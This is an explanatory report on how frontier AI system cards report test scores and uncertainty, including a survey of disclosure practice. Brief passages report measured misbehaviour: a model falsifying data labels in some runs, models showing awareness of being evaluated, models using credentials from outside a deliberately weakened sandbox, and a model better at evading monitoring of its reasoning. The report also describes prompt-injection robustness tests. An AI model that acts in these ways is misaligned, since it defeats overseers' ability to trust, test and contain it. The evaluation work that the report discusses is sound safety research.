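# Statistical reporting in frontier AI system cards

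## What a system card is and how to read a score in one

A system card is a document that an AI developer publishes with a new model to report what the model can do, how it behaved in safety tests, and why the developer considered it fit to release. Some developers call it a model card or model report. Cards have grown long, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, runs to more than 190 pages. It covers weapons-related knowledge, hacking, resistance to misuse and the model's tendency to misbehave, along with ordinary benchmarks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with its flagship model in September, covers a similar range of topics.

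McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capability. They observe that several leading companies and government AI safety institutes regularly publish reports of such tests and cite the results to support claims about risk. Regulators and outside researchers then have to decide how much to trust those claims. For example, the Norwegian research institute Simula compared one Anthropic card with four earlier ones and with cards from OpenAI and Google to judge how transparent and verifiable they were (*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

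A card covers one new model or a few related ones. OpenAI, for example, later added appendices on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to the Astra card. Anthropic also publishes risk reports on a separate schedule, each covering all its models at a given date. Its cards describe how the new model changes the latest risk report, so part of the reasoning behind a release can be in a different document from the scores.

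### From a test result to a safety claim

Developers' safety policies define capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability that require stronger safeguards. No test measures these levels directly, so developers choose a score on a related test as an indicative threshold. For one test, OpenAI rewrote 108 multiple-choice questions about faulty laboratory protocols as open-ended questions, gave them to 19 scientists with PhDs, and set the indicative threshold at the 80th-percentile score, 54%. The model Astra scored 41.36%, below that threshold. But by OpenAI's count, it scored above the indicative thresholds on the other three tests of the same capability, and OpenAI decided to treat it as having reached the capability threshold it calls High.

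A low score on an easy test is good evidence that a model lacks a capability, but a high score on the same test may be only weak evidence that the model has it. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to decide before running a test which scores would settle the question, and call these the "rule out" and "rule in" thresholds.

Other claims compare models. OpenAI describes Astra as more robust than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. As part of the evidence, it reports results on 1,810 attacks from the security company Gray Swan, where the estimated chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol. Comparisons can also support claims about thresholds. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, is below the threshold for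 help with novel chemical or biological weapons, because it is less capable in that field than other Claude models that are also below it. Any mistake in assessing those models would therefore also affect the conclusion about Haiku 5.5.

Scores are only part of the basis for releasing a model. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* quotes OpenAI describing its evaluations as "one part of our decision-making about model safety and deployment".

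### Items and runs in five kinds of test

An item is one question, task or prompt in a test. A run, or trial, is one complete pass by the model through an item or the whole test. What counts as an item or a run depends on the kind of test.

In a question set, an item is a question and a run is one answer to it. OpenAI's virology set has 322 items, and the model gets credit for an item only if it picks every true statement from a list and no false ones.

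In agent tasks, the model works through many steps in a simulated environment using tools such as a command line or a browser. The item is the task and its environment, and a run lasts from a fresh start until the model stops or hits a limit. Large totals can make the evidence look stronger or broader than it is. Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, ran one simulated research task 10,000 times, and Astra falsified data labels in 17 runs. This gives a fairly precise estimate of the rate in that task but doesn't measure the rate in any other. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, the model predicts a property of 1,100 protein sequences, but each run yields a single correlation between the predictions and laboratory results. The sequences are not 1,100 independent tests of the model's skill, since all the predictions may come from one piece of analysis.

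Refusal and jailbreak tests measure whether the model declines harmful requests, whether stated plainly or disguised by an attacker to get past its training. The item is the request or the attack scenario, and a run is one try at it. Anthropic gave Haiku 5.5 each of 61 forbidden cyber requests 10 times, for a total of 61 items and 610 responses. In the Gray Swan test, an attacker's 15 attempts are part of the rule for scoring an item, not separate runs, and a later section covers them.

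In an automated behavioural audit, another AI model usually plays the user and sometimes simulates the tools, while a grading model reads the transcript and scores it for faults such as lying or flattery. The item is the scenario and the run is one session. Anthropic audited Claude Sonnet 5.5 in about 4,100 sessions, but readers can't tell from that figure alone how many distinct scenarios it used.

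Uplift studies are trials that compare people who have access to the model with people who have only existing tools such as internet search, often with participants assigned to the groups at random. The item is the task and each participant's attempt is a run, so the chance error depends mainly on the number of participants. These trials take a lot of effort, and developers do not run them for every model. For example, Anthropic used only automated tests to assess Haiku 5.5's chemical and biological abilities, reasoning that the model is not at the frontier.

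### Why the same model gives different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. A different draw early in an answer can change the reasoning that follows, so an unchanged model may get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Simulated users, simulated tools and grading models add further variation, because they are often language models too.

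Always choosing the most likely token does not reliably remove this variation. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) cites 2024 work by Atil, Aykent and colleagues on non-determinism in nominally deterministic settings. According to *evalci* (2026), a paper presenting a software library for analysing model tests, the same model's results can differ between two tests by more than the reported gap between two different models.

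### Fifty questions, answered once each

Take an invented test of 50 questions on laboratory troubleshooting. A model answers each question once and gets 31 right. The developer reports 62%.

That figure is a point estimate, a single number used to estimate the model's ability on this kind of question. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a statistical guide from Anthropic, treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger pool. It splits the score on each question into a fixed part, which is the model's average on that question over many tries, and a random part that changes from try to try. A different 50 questions, or a second try at the same ones, would probably have given another total. Miller's "true" score is the average over the whole pool.

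The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and that true score. For 31 out of 50, it is the square root of 0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 50, or about 6.9 percentage points; a later section explains the formula. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, here 13.5 points, so it runs from 48.5% to 75.5%. The 95% describes the method rather than any single interval, which either contains the true score or does not. If the developer repeated the evaluation many times with new questions and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true score.

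Suppose the developer had set 70% as the level of concern. The score of 62% is below it, but a model whose true score was exactly 70% would get 31 or fewer of the 50 questions right about one time in seven. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual formula tends to produce error bars that are too small on small, specialised tests. The problem is slight for 31 out of 50, where the Wilson interval, a standard alternative, runs from 48% to 74%, but it gets worse as scores approach 0% or 100%.

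The interval also depends on what the reader wants to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the questions in the test, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance across the broader universe of similar questions. The interval above is for generalized accuracy. An interval for benchmark accuracy on these 50 questions could be narrower, because the choice of questions would no longer add any uncertainty. Nobody can work out how much narrower from one answer per question, since a wrong answer may come from a question the model always fails or from bad luck on one it usually gets right. For dangerous capabilities, generalized accuracy is nearly always the relevant quantity.

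### Errors that more data does not shrink

The error discussed so far is chance error, which shrinks with more data. At the same 62% score, the standard error falls to 3.4 percentage points with 200 questions and to 0.7 with 5,000. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

Systematic error pushes every repetition of a test in the same direction, so more data makes the wrong answer look more precise without correcting it. For example, OpenAI's test of tacit laboratory knowledge has 60 multiple-choice questions and an indicative threshold of 80%. Astra scored 63.33%, but it had refused many of the questions. When OpenAI counted refusals and evasive answers as successes, the score rose to 90.00%. If the lower score comes from one answer per question, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 51% to 76%, which excludes the threshold and could lead a reader to conclude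 that the model falls short. The model's actual knowledge presumably lies somewhere between the two scores, and repeating the test would not have revealed the gap.

A score can also mislead for other reasons. An answer key may contain errors, and McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that grading models favour answers from their own model family. A test may run with the wrong configuration, as happened with OpenAI's health evaluations of Astra, whose published values the company corrected 19 days after release. A model may also behave better because it has noticed the test. Apollo found that Astra voiced awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one reasoning-effort setting (how much the model reasons before it answers) and 50.6% at the highest. Because of this and the short testing time, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were little evidence either way. The questions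 may also be a poor stand-in for the real activity. *NIST benchmark reliability*, a comment to NIST that draws on more than 500 benchmark runs of 14 frontier models, points to a growing number of field reports of a gap between benchmark scores and results in deployment.

The direction of the error matters to a regulator because refusals and test awareness both produce errors that favour release. Refusals make a dangerous capability look smaller than it is, and a model's awareness that it is being tested can make its behaviour look safer than it is.

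### Five facts to look for beside a score

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments on draft guidance, says that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". Until those practices emerge, readers have to check each score for the information needed to interpret it.

| Fact | What it allows | What stays unknown without it |
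|---|---|---|
| Number of items | An estimate of the chance error from the choice of questions | Whether 62% means 31 out of 50 or 3,100 out of 5,000 |
| Number of runs | A view of how much the model varies from try to try | Whether a second run would have given a similar figure |
| Measure of spread, or an interval | A range of true scores that fit the result | Whether a gap from a threshold or another model exceeds chance |
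| Sampling settings | A comparison between test conditions and real use | Whether the test drew out the model's full ability |
| Snapshot tested | A link between the score and the released model | Whether the score describes the model that people can use |

The STREAM standard calls for all five. Its model example reports a mean score of 47.3% over 10 full runs, with a 95% interval from 42.1% to 52.5%. The run-to-run spread in a neighbouring example (a standard deviation of 8.2 points) would by itself produce an interval about that wide. The interval therefore appears to cover variation between runs on the same questions but not the uncertainty from the choice of questions, so an interval needs a note on what it covers.

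A score can also depend on which snapshot, or saved version of the model from training, was tested. Anthropic states that the evaluations in its Opus 5 card come from the final snapshot with safeguards included, unless it specifies otherwise. It also keeps a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. That version suits tests of dangerous knowledge, where refusals get in the way, but it can't show how often the released model refuses. OpenAI warns that its comparison figures for previously launched models may come from later versions of those models and may differ from the values it published at launch.

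## How often model reports give statistical detail, according to published surveys

Three published surveys bear on how often safety scores are reported without an interval. One rated the chemical and biological tests in three developers' reports, another ran an automatic check over about 100,000 public test results, and the third scored 20 evaluation reports for the context they give. Only the first looked for measures of uncertainty. A brief search found no 2026 survey that counts intervals, runs or sample sizes in the safety sections of system cards.

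### Three model reports against the STREAM standard

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) checks the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. The reports came out between April and June 2025, before STREAM existed. All three companies had voluntarily committed to test for chemical and biological risks and had published enough detail to rate. Some other developers had released no report for their flagship model or had said too little about these tests to be included, so the sample is drawn from the more open developers.

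The analysts rated each benchmark in each report separately, marking every applicable criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. A partial rating requires everything that STREAM's scoring guide lists as a minimum, and a full rating also requires all or most of the items listed for full credit. A report that withheld a detail for security reasons could still earn credit by providing a third party's attestation. Two analysts rated most benchmarks independently, although only one made the first ratings for Gemini. All three authors then settled disagreements together and invited the companies' safety teams to object. The authors, who had also helped write STREAM, accept that reasonable observers could disagree with some of their ratings.

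Only criterion 4.ii concerns chance error. It covers whether a report gives uncertainty measures and the number of evaluation runs. Because both share one rating, the ratings cannot show how often reports give each. The number of items and the model version have their own criteria. Sampling settings fall under criterion 3.iii, which covers whether a report gives a detailed account of elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and settings that testers use to get a model's best performance.

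The Gemini, Claude and o3 reports all include variants of the Virology Capabilities Test, made by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Only the Gemini report gives labelled confidence intervals for its results on this test. Without a label, an error bar might show one standard error or a 95% interval, which is about twice as long. OpenAI's report gives a score of 59% for both o3 and its earlier model o1, in an easier answer format than SecureBio recommends. On a test of 322 questions, the size of the virology set that OpenAI later used for Astra, a score of 59% from one answer per question has a 95% interval of about 5 points either side. Two models with equal scores could therefore differ by several points in true accuracy, and the report prints nothing beside the scores to show this.

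Whether a report gives an interval is a poor guide to how thorough the rest of it is. The Gemini report left out human expert scores on the virology test, which the other two reports included. Its best-documented benchmarks met only 5 of 19 applicable criteria, even counting partial ratings, while the best result in the Claude report was 11 of 23. The level of detail also varied between tests in the same report. In the o3 report, a test of laboratory protocols met 11 of 20 criteria and a set of long-form questions on biological risk met 8 of 22.

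Reed and colleagues report that 16 of 23 criteria were at least partially met by one or more benchmarks in their sample, that 8 of those 16 were fully met by at least one, and that no report met the remaining seven. (STREAM has 28 criteria, but some are alternatives, such as those for human graders and those for automatic ones, and counting each set of alternatives once would give 23.) Because one benchmark is enough for a criterion to count, these totals describe the best reporting available in spring 2025, and the typical benchmark did much worse.

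Full details of elicitation, which include sampling settings, are among the seven criteria that none of the three reports met. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may withhold these details because they could help attackers or have commercial value, and recommend that developers show them to an independent third party who can vouch for them publicly. Neither reason is a strong one for withholding an interval or the number of runs, which would not help an attacker.

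The number of questions is equally harmless to publish, and the survey lists it among the details that developers could often copy from a benchmark's original paper. It also helps readers judge how uncertain a score is. According to the Claude report, its private test of bioweapons knowledge has 33 questions. If a model answered each question once and got about half right, the 95% interval would extend about 17 percentage points either side of the score.

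The survey leaves out red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, and trials with human participants, because STREAM does not yet cover them. It also leaves out cyber tests and tests for misbehaviour. The authors' impression is that model reports have become more detailed over time, so the survey's findings may not hold for 2026 cards.

### Sampling settings in a database of public results

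*Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that gathers published test results into one database and flags missing information. According to the paper's abstract, in June 2026 it held 101,843 results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, from 30 organisations. Of these results, 96.5% lack at least one field needed to rerun the test.

That percentage is based on the platform's 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a metric, of which 48,698 have a gap. The software flags a result if any required field is empty. For an ordinary test, the required fields are the temperature, which is missing from 93.9% of the combinations, and the maximum number of tokens the model may write, which is missing from 95.6%. Tests of agents also require the test software, the evaluation plan and the limits placed on the run. The plan and the limits are missing for every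 agent test in the database.

The two basic fields, temperature and token limit, are both sampling settings. The check does not cover the number of items, the number of runs or any measure of spread, so a single-run point estimate can pass and a score with an interval can fail. The share of scores that lack an uncertainty measure could therefore be higher or lower than 96.5%.

Ghosh and colleagues also compared developers with outside testers, using the 180 model-benchmark pairings for which the database has results from both. On average, the developers' records filled 0.0% of the basic fields and the third parties' records filled 16.6%. Both groups ran the same benchmarks on the same models, so the gap cannot come from running different tests. The paper concludes that the problem is more severe in developers' own reporting. But the 180 pairings are only 0.4% of the 49,865 in the database,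 and they all involve tests that outsiders can run, whereas many of the tests behind a card's claims about dangerous capabilities are private.

A more serious problem is that a field may be empty even though the developer published the setting. The platform's data come from converters for common testing software, copies of leaderboards and volunteers. A converter that reads a test's log can record the temperature automatically, whereas a leaderboard may list little more than a model's name and its score. One record printed in the paper, for OpenAI's GPT-4o on the HELM test suite, came from a file behind a leaderboard and lists the version of the testing software as "unknown". The database could likewise miss a setting that a developer states in an appendix, many pages from the score. The paper acknowledges that a field may be empty by choice or because nobody captured the information, and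 that results in the database probably differ systematically from those outside it.

The paper reports that the median benchmark has only 10.7% of 28 documentation fields filled, but this low figure mostly reflects how the platform collects the documentation. The platform takes many of those fields from automatically generated descriptions, which have so far been generated for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. Among the benchmarks with results for GPT-5, those with a description have 93% of the fields filled and the others 11%.

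Developers' documents also supply only a small part of the database. It has 213 results for GPT-5, and only 27 came from the model's developer. Of the 213, 202 lack at least one of the basic fields. On MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, 383 of the 401 models have only third-party results. A reporting rate computed from these records therefore mainly describes how leaderboards and independent testers report results.

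Most of the database has little to do with safety either. Safety is one of 18 benchmark categories, and the paper does not report how often settings are missing within it. A language model assigned the categories from the benchmarks' names, and people then reviewed its choices. The safety label covers harm avoidance, toxicity and red-teaming, so it misses some tests relevant to safety claims. For example, CloningScenarios, a set of laboratory biology questions that developers have used to assess biological risk, is labeled "robustness", a label the paper marks as doubtful. Only 0.8% of the results for safety benchmarks come from the developer alone, compared with 15.1% for agent benchmarks. Normally only the developer reports results from its private safety tests, so the database probably contains very few such results.

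The database includes cases where settings are missing and two sources disagree. The platform flags a disagreement when scores for the same model, benchmark and metric differ by more than 5% of the metric's range. It flagged 94 (52%) of the 181 groups of results in which more than one organisation reported the same metric. The share falls to 7.2% across all pairs of model and benchmark that more than one party reported.

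The flag does not account for chance error. On a 50-question test, a difference of three answers triggers the flag, though two runs of an unchanged model could easily differ by that much. Other gaps are far too large to be due to chance. Three organisations reported GPT-5 scores ranging from 84.7% to 98.9% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. With a difference of 71 problems, they almost certainly tested or scored the model differently. When reports omit the settings, readers cannot tell which score, if any, reflects the conditions of real use.

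### Twenty evaluation reports scored for context

In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 20 reports on advanced models from 2023 to 2025, some from developers and others from outside testers such as the UK's AI Security Institute. They scored each report from 0 to 2 on nine components, none of which is about statistics. The components include who did the testing, what access the testers had and whether they had conflicts of interest.

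The component closest to statistical detail is "how", which covers the test's set-up, the reasons for thinking that it measures the capability in question, and advice on interpreting the scores. Seventeen of the 20 reports scored 1, meaning minimal information, and three scored 2, for an average of 1.15. The accompanying checklist has no question about intervals, runs or sample sizes. According to an appendix, other experts want reports to explain their choice of statistical validity measures, but audit cards do not include this. A report could therefore score 2 on "how" without giving any intervals, or score 1 despite giving an interval for every test result, so the survey does not show how often reports give statistical detail.

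### What the surveys measured, fact by fact

The table sets the three surveys against the five facts that a reader needs beside a score.

| Fact | Reed and colleagues | Ghosh and colleagues | Staufer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of items | Rated for each benchmark | Outside the rerun check | Not scored |
| Number of runs | Rated together with uncertainty | Outside the rerun check | Not scored |
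| Measure of spread, or an interval | On the virology test, labelled intervals in 1 of 3 reports | Outside the rerun check | Not scored |
| Sampling settings | Full elicitation details in 0 of 3 reports | Temperature missing from 93.9% of combinations, token limit from 95.6% | Not scored separately |
| Snapshot tested | Rated for each benchmark | Outside the rerun check | Part of a broader score for scope |

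The evidence is strongest for sampling settings, which two surveys found incomplete nearly everywhere, one by reading developers' reports and the other by checking a database. STREAM's elicitation criterion also covers prompts, so a report that stated its temperature but left out its prompts would not get full credit, whereas the database check ignores prompts. Neither survey gives the share of system cards that state a temperature or a reasoning-effort setting.

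The published evidence on intervals covers three reports and one test in spring 2025, and one of the three reports labelled intervals for that test. If the three were a random sample, the exact 95% confidence interval for the share of all reports that label intervals on such a test would run from about 1% to 91%. They were not a random sample. The selection favoured companies that publish more, which would make one in three too high for the industry at the time. If reporting has improved since then, as Reed and colleagues believe, one in three could be too low for 2026.

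Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, argue that the more consequential a claim about an AI system is, the harder it is for outsiders to reproduce. They say safety evaluations typically offer only a summary statistic. For support, they cite assessments of general transparency, including an index on which developers averaged 40 points out of 100 in 2025. Their judgement is about disclosure as a whole and is not based on a count of reported intervals or runs.

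Regulators therefore can't use these surveys to judge whether a card that omits intervals is worse than its peers, and developers can't cite them to show that the omission is normal practice. To measure how common the omission is, a survey would have to record the number of items, the number of runs and the interval separately for each safety-relevant result, because a card can give all three for one test and none for the next.

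## What the 2026 system cards state and leave out

The count below records the five facts separately for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta. It draws on executive summaries, individual passages from the cards, and published accounts that quote the cards or report their results. It does not cover the full results tables, where intervals and run counts would normally appear, so a fact missing from the count may still appear in the card. The count is also too small to show how common any omission is.

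### The rule for the count

Developers replace their cards quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on 17 November, about two months after the card for GPT-6 Astra, and covers GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Anthropic published its card for Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and announced a newer flagship on 9 November, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has stricter safeguards on biology and cybersecurity. The newest flagship card in Google DeepMind's full list, *Model cards*, is for Gemini 4 Argon and is dated 13 October. The count also uses xAI's cards for Grok 4.6 and the earlier Grok 4.20, and Meta's safety and preparedness report on Muse Spark.

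A result is safety-relevant if the developer uses it to support a statement about dangerous capability, misbehaviour or the strength of safeguards. Most of the results here come from the sections on biology and chemistry, cyber, and misalignment.

Each fact gets one of four codes:

- **Given:** the developer states the fact exactly.
- **Partly given:** the developer mentions it but leaves out something a reader would need in order to use it, such as the size of a margin of error.
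- **Not found:** the fact is missing from a text that the count covers line by line. The only such text is part of the Opus 5.5 executive summary.
- **Could not be checked:** the passages in the count do not deal with the fact, which may well appear elsewhere in the card.

For each fact, the table shows the fullest statement in any of a developer's 2026 cards or model reports. One well-described test is enough for a "given", so the table shows each developer's best reporting in these passages. A typical result may come with less information.

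| Developer | Number of items | Number of runs | Spread or interval | Sampling settings | Snapshot tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Given: 60, 108 and 322 questions in three biology tests of GPT-6 Astra | Given: 10,000 in Apollo's test of Astra on one research task | Could not be checked | Partly given: reasoning level for GPT-5.6 safety tests | Partly given: July and August versions of GPT-5.6 kept apart |
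| Anthropic | Given: 1,829 vulnerabilities in a cyber test of Mythos 5.2 | Given: 10 for each of 61 requests in a cyber test of Haiku 5.5 | Partly given: a margin of error for Opus 5.5, without its size | Could not be checked | Given: final snapshot for Opus 5, unless specified otherwise |
| Google DeepMind | Could not be checked | Could not be checked | Could not be checked | Could not be checked | Could not be checked |
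| xAI | Could not be checked | Could not be checked | Could not be checked | Partly given: single-agent mode for Grok 4.20 | Given: final deployed version of Grok 4.6, unless stated otherwise |
| Meta | Could not be checked | Could not be checked | Could not be checked | Could not be checked | Could not be checked |

Of the table's 25 cells, six are marked "given", four "partly given" and 15 "could not be checked". Ten of those 15 are for Google DeepMind and Meta, so the table cannot be used to rank the five companies.

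### Comparisons in an executive summary

Many readers will see only a card's summary. The summary that opens Anthropic's Opus 5.5 card contains 12 comparisons with earlier models in its paragraphs on risk policy, cyber, and safeguards and harmlessness. Two concern biology, one AI research ability, two cyber, and seven how the model handles harmful or sensitive conversations. None includes a score, a number of items or a number of runs.

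One of the 12 refers to chance error. Opus 5.5 scored "slightly lower" than its predecessor on election integrity, a gap that Anthropic describes as "within the margin of error". The statement doesn't include the scores or the size of the margin, or indicate whether the margin covers the choice of questions, the variation between runs or both.

Anthropic uses "slightly" for three other differences in the same paragraphs. Opus 5.5 was slightly less likely than Opus 5 to give harmless responses in single-turn tests, slightly more even-handed on political prompts, and at or slightly above Mythos 5.1 in AI research ability. Anthropic mentions a margin of error only for the fourth difference, so readers cannot tell from the summary whether any of these three is within its margin.

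OpenAI's summary of the GPT-6.2 card has a similar style, judging by the passages that the newsletter writer thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI reports that the two models performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on "most alignment evaluations", and that GPT-6.2 Astra was better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning "in some tests". The quoted sentences don't give the counts or totals behind "most" and "some".

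Adding the two scores and the number of items would lengthen the summary by about ten words per comparison. These figures may be in the body of the card.

Cards also use the word "uncertainty" for doubt about a judgement rather than for chance error. In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributes one of its assessments to "increased uncertainty" after disclosures about how its models had behaved in cyber evaluations. In a safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind calls its estimates of harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse "highly uncertain" because there is little historical or empirical data. Neither is a measure of spread, which would show how far a test score might move if the developer ran the test again.

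### How the figures differ between sections for one model

The results for Mythos 5.2 show how much reporting can vary between risk areas. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports the main cyber and misalignment figures. In the cyber test, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 previously published software vulnerabilities, and Opus 5.5 with its safeguards disabled rediscovered 81.3%. Because the total is exact, a reader can calculate that Mythos 5.2 found about 1,639.

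The misalignment test put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them from other systems. Most scenarios could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 21% for Mythos 5.1. The article reports "more than 1,800" scenarios, so Mythos 5.2 did this in an estimated 56 of them. The article does not mention repeats, so, as with the audit of Sonnet 5.5, a reader can't tell how many scenarios were distinct.

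For biology, Anthropic had people work with the model on two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes the card's finding that 13 of 16 participants in the first and 14 of 16 in the second said they could not have finished the task within 16 hours without the model. Raw counts like these are the clearest reporting in the sample because they show the size of the group and how to compute the percentage, although these counts record the participants' own opinions.

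The same passage also reports that graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. The quoted text does not give the number of graders or how far they disagreed, so an average of 15 could come from estimates between 13 and 17 days or between 3 and 40.

Anthropic also says an unnamed security firm found that one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos 5.2 discovered had been missed by every other frontier model the firm tested. Help Net Security's account of the claim doesn't include the number of bugs or the number of other models.

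Some of the relevant evidence is outside the card. thezvi cites an estimate by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, that AI is speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9 and potentially up to 3. The estimate concerns a newer internal model. In the Opus 5.5 summary, Anthropic says only that its internal measures "do not show a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration", without giving the measured value. A regulator who wants to know how close the company is to a factor of 2 would learn more from METR's estimate, even though it has no lower limit.

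### Different kinds of evidence in one biology section

The contents list of the GPT-6.2 card divides the biology tests into three groups. The first two contain the evaluations OpenAI uses to assess its High and Critical capability levels, and the third contains "additional informational assessments". The cyber and AI self-improvement sections also list informational assessments separately. This separation shows readers which results bear directly on threshold decisions and therefore need the fullest statistical detail.

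The grouping also affects how much weight the outside evidence appears to carry. According to thezvi, OpenAI's own tests found a slight regression at the High level and a small net gain at the Critical level, while the outside tester Sequitur Research found large improvements and SecureBio found mixed results. His section numbers put both outside evaluations in the third group, if the numbering follows the contents list. The card's main biology results would then have a different status from Sequitur's, which disagree with them most.

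The tests in this section do not share a unit either. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, reproduces OpenAI's descriptions of three of them, all of which OpenAI calls exploratory:

- **Bio-Probe** asks the model to predict whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. OpenAI "collected 21 private experimental results from seven academics" that had not been shared publicly. In each trial the model sees one hypothesis and estimates its probability. The description does not say whether each result comes with one hypothesis or several, so 21 may not be the number of items.
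- **EUREKA-Bench** asks the model to develop new methods for prediction tasks in computational biology. OpenAI lists five subject areas, from enzyme function to the interaction of phages with their hosts, and scores accuracy and novelty separately. The description gives the areas but no number of tasks.
- **Sequitur's test** measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model can carry out alone. It involves modifying the DNA of three harmless organisms that stand in for dangerous ones.

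Bio-Probe's description is the most informative of the three. It gives the figure 21, the source of the data and the reason the model is unlikely to have seen the answers in training. It also gives the number of contributors, seven, which is useful because results from one laboratory may resemble each other.

For some of OpenAI's AI self-improvement tests, the number of items hardly matters. The NanoGPT test measures whether the model can cut the time needed to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy. This is a single task, so the only sample is the set of repeated runs. If a card gives one result for such a test without the number of runs, the reader can't tell whether it came from a typical attempt or the best one. MLE-Bench Revised has the model enter machine-learning competitions and ranks its performance against reference solutions, so the number of competitions matters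 as well as the number of runs.

### Settings and versions stated once for the whole card

Developers often state test conditions once and apply them to many results. In its August update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it ran all safety evaluations, such as those on disallowed content and mental health, at the models' "lowest reasoning deployment settings", to reflect the vast majority of usage. It treats capability assessments separately. A refusal rate and a capability score from that card therefore probably come from different ways of running the model.

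The same document distinguishes the models OpenAI released in August from the July versions, which stayed in use in some products. Both are named GPT-5.6, so a score reported without the month could belong to either. Giving the month is less precise than naming the exact snapshot, but it prevents the most likely confusion.

xAI makes a comparable statement for Grok 4.6, whose results come from "the final deployed checkpoint" unless stated otherwise. (A checkpoint is a snapshot.) For an earlier model, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) says that the evaluations use single-agent mode unless noted. This matters because customers can also run Grok 4.20 in a mode in which several agents work together, and a single-agent score does not show what that mode can do.

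Such blanket statements save space and cover results that would otherwise have no stated conditions. But each exception appears elsewhere in the card, so a reader who takes one figure from a table has to check both the general statement and the text around the table.

Anthropic's Opus 5.5 summary covers at least two configurations, and neither is exactly what customers receive. Anthropic tested the model as an agent without the additional safeguards that it applies in production. To measure how well the model could plan and run a covert influence campaign, the company used a helpful-only variant with reduced safety training. Anthropic states these differences beside the results, which is the right place for them.

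### Revised cards and tests without published results

A figure in a card can also change after publication. In the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), Google DeepMind says it may update its cards, for example to add new evaluations as it improves or revises a model. Its list of cards labels every date "Updated", so readers can't tell from the list when a card first appeared or what changed. OpenAI includes a change log in the GPT-6.2 card, and thezvi noticed that the company had also reworded a passage on AI self-improvement on launch day. Anyone who relies on a figure from a card should keep a dated copy.

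The count can only include results that developers publish. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, which concerns an earlier generation of models, thezvi complained that Google had described tests of Gemini 3 Pro and said it had learned a lot from them, but had not given the results. He found several similar omissions in Anthropic's 150-page card. A count of missing intervals leaves out such tests, although readers learn less from them than from a percentage reported without an interval.

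A system card's length matters less than whether a reader can trace its claims back to the evidence. In *GPT 5.5*, thezvi calls OpenAI's cards "stingy" next to Anthropic's, but a shorter card with ten well-documented tests can be easier to check than a long one with fifty scores. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, an analysis of eight documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, asks whether an outsider can follow a card from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the safeguards and the remaining risk. It argues that when an outsider can't, the public is left with a summary of the institution's judgement. Without the number of items, the number of runs and the uncertainty interval, a reader cannot tell how well the test supports the safety claim or the conclusions that follow from it.

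## Working out the uncertainty from sample size and repeated runs

If a card gives a score and the number of items but no interval, a reader can work out a reasonable interval with a calculator. Repeated runs make the estimate more precise, but less so than the same number of answers to different items would. If the card also omits the number of items, the reader can sometimes narrow it down from the percentage.

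### An interval from a score and a number of items

Take a test with one answer per question, scored right or wrong. If a model has a chance p of answering correctly, one answer has a variance of p × (1 − p). (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean.) Averaging over n independent answers divides the variance by n, and the standard error is the square root of the result:

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

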